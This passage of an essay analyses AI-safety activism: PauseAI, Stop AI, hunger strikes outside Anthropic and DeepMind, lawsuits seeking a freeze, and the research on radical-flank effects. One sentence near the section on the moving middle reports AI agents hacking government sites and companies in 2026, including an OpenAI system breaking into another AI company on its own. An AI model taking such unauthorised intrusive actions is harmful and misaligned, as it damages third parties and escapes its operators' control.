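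The walkout was a rally on the pavement, which is an ordinary political tactic. Chenoweth and Schock would count a strike as direct action, but two dozen people missing work probably had little effect on their employers.

The protesters' reasons were also fairly ordinary. Some of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". This choice of message may have helped them politically. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction did worst in every demographic group. A movement can therefore make a very large demand without using its most alarming rhetoric, though the study did not test how such demands or rhetoric affect more moderate groups.

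Three weeks after the walkout, Irreplaceable's education fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The headline of Public Citizen's own announcement is a little narrower, referring to advanced systems "that Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". Even so, the plaintiffs are seeking almost as much as Stop AI does, by about the most conventional means available.

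A lawsuit also differs from a petition because a judge could order the companies to stop. That probably won't happen, but the loss would be so large that even a small chance might matter. Suppose a halt would cost a company $500 billion, and its lawyers think that a new audit law would make judges less willing to step in, cutting the chance of a halt by a tenth of a percentage point. Accepting the law would then save the company an expected

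0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million,

which may well be more than the audits would cost. But the company's lawyers might instead conclude that an audit law would give the next plaintiffs more evidence to use in court, and fight it harder.

### Blocking the doors

Stop AI's members block office entrances and sometimes chain the doors shut. Police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, outside OpenAI in February 2025.

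On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated at the company's headquarters in San Francisco. Police arrested four of them for blocking the front doors, again including Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI more than a year earlier after internal disputes. According to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026), the demonstrators called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, train or refine themselves. Such a ban would still allow people to develop AI, so this demand was more limited than Stop AI's official one.

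Protesters in New York used the same tactic on the same day with quite different goals. They rushed to block the door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square, and police arrested at least four. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they were angry that workers' pensions would end up invested in Anthropic, and that the company supplied military and surveillance technology. Yet KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) summarises the day as "Anti-AI protests in San Francisco and New York over AI risk". If KQED meant the Nasdaq protest, its summary omits the concern about pensions.

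PauseAI supporters also object to the label "anti-AI." When Transformer used it in its November 2025 guide, they pointed out that many of them like technology and oppose only AGI. Transformer amended the article to make clear that not all the groups oppose every form of AI. Assimilation is easy when journalists use one label for all the groups.

### Hunger strikes

Reichstadter began the first hunger strike on 1 September 2025, outside Anthropic. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no food, and stopped after 30 days. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists his three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk people's lives. The first two demands, but not the third, are sweeping like Stop AI's goals.

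A few days later, Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. He asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models, the most advanced ones, if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Denys Sheremet, who had joined him, carried on. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded publicly.

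Trazzi's demand looks small because it would cost DeepMind nothing unless its rivals agreed. Its expected cost is

c = r × H,

where r is the chance that all the rivals agree and H is what a joint halt would cost DeepMind. If r is 0.1% and H is £20 billion, the promise costs an expected £20 million. But a public promise from DeepMind might make the other companies more likely to agree, which was presumably the point of asking for it. If it raised r to 5%, the expected cost would be £1 billion. The demand is moderate only as long as nobody expects it to work.

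Callender, who is 22, began his strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026 and was on his tenth day on 2 December. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, gives his main call as "stop doing RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. But Callender also published eight conditions and said he would end the strike if any one of them came true. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes them all. Four would require somebody to act on AI:

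- Anthropic puts a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone", with an explanation of the risk
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty between two countries
- governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States

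The other four include his health falling below limits he has set himself and a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours.

It is hard to say how radical Callender's demands are. He clearly wants a halt, but Anthropic could end the strike by meeting any one of his conditions, including the easiest. The company had already warned investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the label would give customers much the same warning in blunter words. TechSpot's headline mentions only the warning and Davis's mentions only self-improving AI, so their readers would get different ideas of what he wanted. Just Stop Oil had a similar problem when the public thought it wanted to end all oil use at once.

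The warning would at least be an effective concession, since it would end nearly all the trouble Callender was causing Anthropic. He said that if the company agreed, he would take the same demand to OpenAI. But one protester was little trouble for a company that had already waited out a 30-day hunger strike. Managers may also worry that giving in once would encourage more hunger strikes outside their offices.

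### How the middle has moved

Groups that are moderate in both goals and tactics have generally asked for what Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, calls "low-hanging fruit", such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Encode, which he considers an effective organisation, helped sponsor a 2025 California law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety frameworks. Compared with that law, a pause is a radical demand. But how radical a goal seems depends on what people compare it with, and in AI policy that has changed quickly.

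In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed an open letter asking companies to pause, but the companies carried on. PauseAI took its central demand from the letter. In mid-2025, Congress debated whether to stop American states from regulating AI, until 99 senators voted against doing so. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Later that month, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Irreplaceable quotes both him and Sanders on its page for the walkout.

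A pause is still not a moderate demand everywhere. Slowing down is a smaller step than stopping, Sanders is one of the most left-wing members of the Senate, and Congress had not passed the bill by the time of the November lawsuit. But PauseAI and the head of a leading AI company now disagree much less than they did in 2023. PauseAI could go from a radical flank to a moderate faction without changing its demand, and Stop AI would then be a radical flank to PauseAI as well as to Encode.

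The public may never have thought a pause extreme. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund, Social Change Lab writes that polls consistently show majorities in favour of pausing risky AI research. If the public never did think it extreme, the views that changed were mainly those of officials and companies, and a survey of the public would miss most of the shift.

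A demand can also become more radical over time. In 2023, PauseAI wanted no models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. That would have stopped the next generation of products, but today the same rule would mean withdrawing three years of products that more than a billion people use. Leicht similarly argues that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would already have an unworkable demand.

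The protesters may not have caused the shift among moderates. AI agents also hacked into government websites and companies in 2026, including in July, when an OpenAI system broke into another AI company by itself. Swenson reports that such incidents deepened public concern, and they could have changed politicians' minds even if no protesters had blocked doors.

### Arguments inside the movement

Trazzi turned to a hunger strike after a short PauseAI protest that he found too easy to ignore. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he says companies feel pressure when protesters come every day and are "actually being annoying". Critics within the movement replied that a hunger strike is an empty threat unless the striker is willing to die, and that nobody should be. They also thought passers-by would learn only that one man was frightened, not that many scientists were, or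 why. Supporters answered that Trazzi had got press coverage and sympathetic conversations with DeepMind employees, and that if even one chief executive responded, the others would look bad. The critics' argument about threats is stronger, since neither company gave way, but a strike that fails to coerce a company can still start a conversation among its staff.

Some activists want disruption because they think their tactics should match the danger they see. People who believe that AI may soon kill everybody mostly hold polite rallies, and Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures. The gap may exist because activists doubt such measures would work, and good reasons for alarm are not evidence that tactics like blocking a door will help.

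The fullest case for a radical flank concerns the companies' own employees. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, analysed 153 political actions by Google and Microsoft employees reported in American newspapers. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22%, and lawsuits made up 16%. Abdalla argues that these tactics are mild by the standards of the old labour movement, and that employers have learnt to cope with them by punishing activists and writing contracts that can't be cancelled under pressure from workers. He thinks a radical flank would make the existing activists look like the reasonable alternative.

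He also asked current and former employees who had taken part in such actions to compare 37 kinds of action. They saw four at a time and picked the one with the most impact and the one with the least. Each action's score was

(times picked as most − times picked as least) ÷ times shown.

If an action appeared eight times and raters picked it as most effective four times and least effective once, it would score (4 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.375. Actions that they thought riskier for the worker generally also scored higher for impact, with a correlation of 0.58. They rated violence highest on both risk and impact. They rated violence against oneself as the least effective kind of violence, though their scores for it differed greatly from person to person. Strikes and disruptive sit-ins ranked highest among protests.

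The scores are activists' opinions, and only five people completed the full comparison. Feinberg and colleagues found that activists tend to overrate the popularity of extreme tactics, so the scores are better evidence of what tech workers might be willing to try than of what would succeed. Abdalla calls the research on flanks mixed and warns that a flank that goes too far could discredit the whole movement.

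His advice to moderates is more doubtful. He wants them to use the attention radicals attract without unduly criticizing radical tactics. In the Austrian experiment, a radical flank helped moderates only when they distanced themselves from it. It is also unclear which movement the flank would belong to. The workers' most common concern was their own conditions (28% of actions), and 14% of actions were about Palestine or war. Google engineers who went on strike over a military contract would not obviously be a flank of PauseAI.

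Still, Abdalla's argument has one advantage over the case for street protest. Employees are better placed to cause trouble that a company might make concessions to end, because they can withhold work it needs, while protesters outside disrupt it very little.

Leicht argues against building a mass movement at all. He accepts that radicals can help moderates if people see the two as clearly distinct and can't link them, but he thinks these conditions are very unlikely to hold in AI safety. Few people know who is who in the field, and protest groups and policy organisations may share funders. Opponents could then use any protester's misstep against everyone who wants AI regulation.

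Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab is more hopeful, though she agrees that violence can tarnish a whole movement. She points to Insulate Britain, whose unpopular roadblocks drew attention to home insulation and, she argues, helped more moderate groups win policy changes. But Insulate Britain's demand was modest, closer to that of Trazzi's strike or the easiest of Callender's conditions to meet than to Stop AI's call for a permanent ban.

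Events have supported both sides of this argument. The groups look distinct to anyone who follows them closely. Stop AI's activists have interrupted AI safety events to insult the speakers, and PauseAI's American branch says it has never worked with Stop AI. But in November 2025, Kirchner fell out with Stop AI over what he saw as a softening of its message. According to Matthew Hall, the group's leader, Kirchner hit him and said "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled Kirchner and alerted the police, and OpenAI locked down its offices, although the group's members said they knew of no specific threat. PauseAI condemned his actions and said it had no affiliation with him, but Transformer's guide noted that he had helped organise a PauseAI protest the year before.

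PauseAI had to distance itself again after a violent attack in 2026. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the man linked to the attack had posted 34 messages in the group's public chat forum. PauseAI "unequivocally condemns" the attack, and its rules forbid even peaceful lawbreaking. But a group with an open forum can't choose who joins it, and the group's rules attract little news coverage.

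### What earlier research would predict

No published study seems to have measured a flank effect in AI activism, so any prediction has to come from other movements.

Of these protests, the calls for a freeze are the most likely to help through their goals. In the survey experiments on policies, an extreme proposal made a moderate one look more centrist. Supporters of AI regulation already have specific moderate proposals, such as audits. A senator who hesitates over an audit bill may find it easier to accept when the alternative is stopping development altogether. As with the filter in the river town, the danger is that companies will describe audits as the first step towards a ban.

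Stop AI's blockades should neither help nor hurt moderates much. Simpson and colleagues found a small gain for moderates, but from flanks far more violent than Stop AI, and the large French experiment found no gain. The clearest prediction is that Stop AI itself will be unpopular. It may be even less popular when people compare it with PauseAI, since American participants in Dasch and colleagues' study turned sharply against a radical group after reading that it had split from a peaceful one over tactics.

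There is almost no evidence about the effects of the hunger strikes. They might win sympathy for the whole movement, as the laboratory study of rebel groups tentatively suggests, but people may also find it merely odd that a man would go without food to demand a warning label.

Moderates such as Encode might also affect the radicals. If a transparency law passed, some worried people could conclude that the government had dealt with the problem and stop protesting. But Leicht thinks such laws are too small to rally a movement in the first place, so there may be few protesters who would stop.

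All these predictions assume that people can tell the groups apart. By 2023, most British people had heard of Just Stop Oil, and they had known Friends of the Earth for decades. AI protest is much newer. A Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) described resistance to AI as scattered and local, and found that it had not yet formed a movement like the climate movement. Someone who has never heard of Encode can't think it looks reasonable compared with Stop AI, and may assume that the people behind Stop AI's blockades are the whole movement.

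AI is also unusual because companies themselves warn of its dangers. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of existential risks, whereas meat producers give no such warning about meat. A protester with the same message as Anthropic therefore looks less extreme, which reduces the contrast between her and moderates. The company's warning may also make people more willing to forgive her disruption, or make them wonder why she is targeting a company that already agrees with her about the danger.

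Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund says that "virtually no empirical research exists on how to mobilize around AI governance". The experiments it planned there compare messages about different harms, such as job losses and surveillance, and not the effects of one group on another. Testing for a flank effect would take a larger sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one that Simpson and colleagues found, researchers would need about

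2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.14² = 800

people for each version of the story. They could describe a peaceful call for a ban, a blockade for a ban, a peaceful call for a warning label and a blockade for a warning label, and leave a fifth group of participants to read only about Encode. That would take 4,000 people, and another 800 if the researchers wanted to include a hunger strike.
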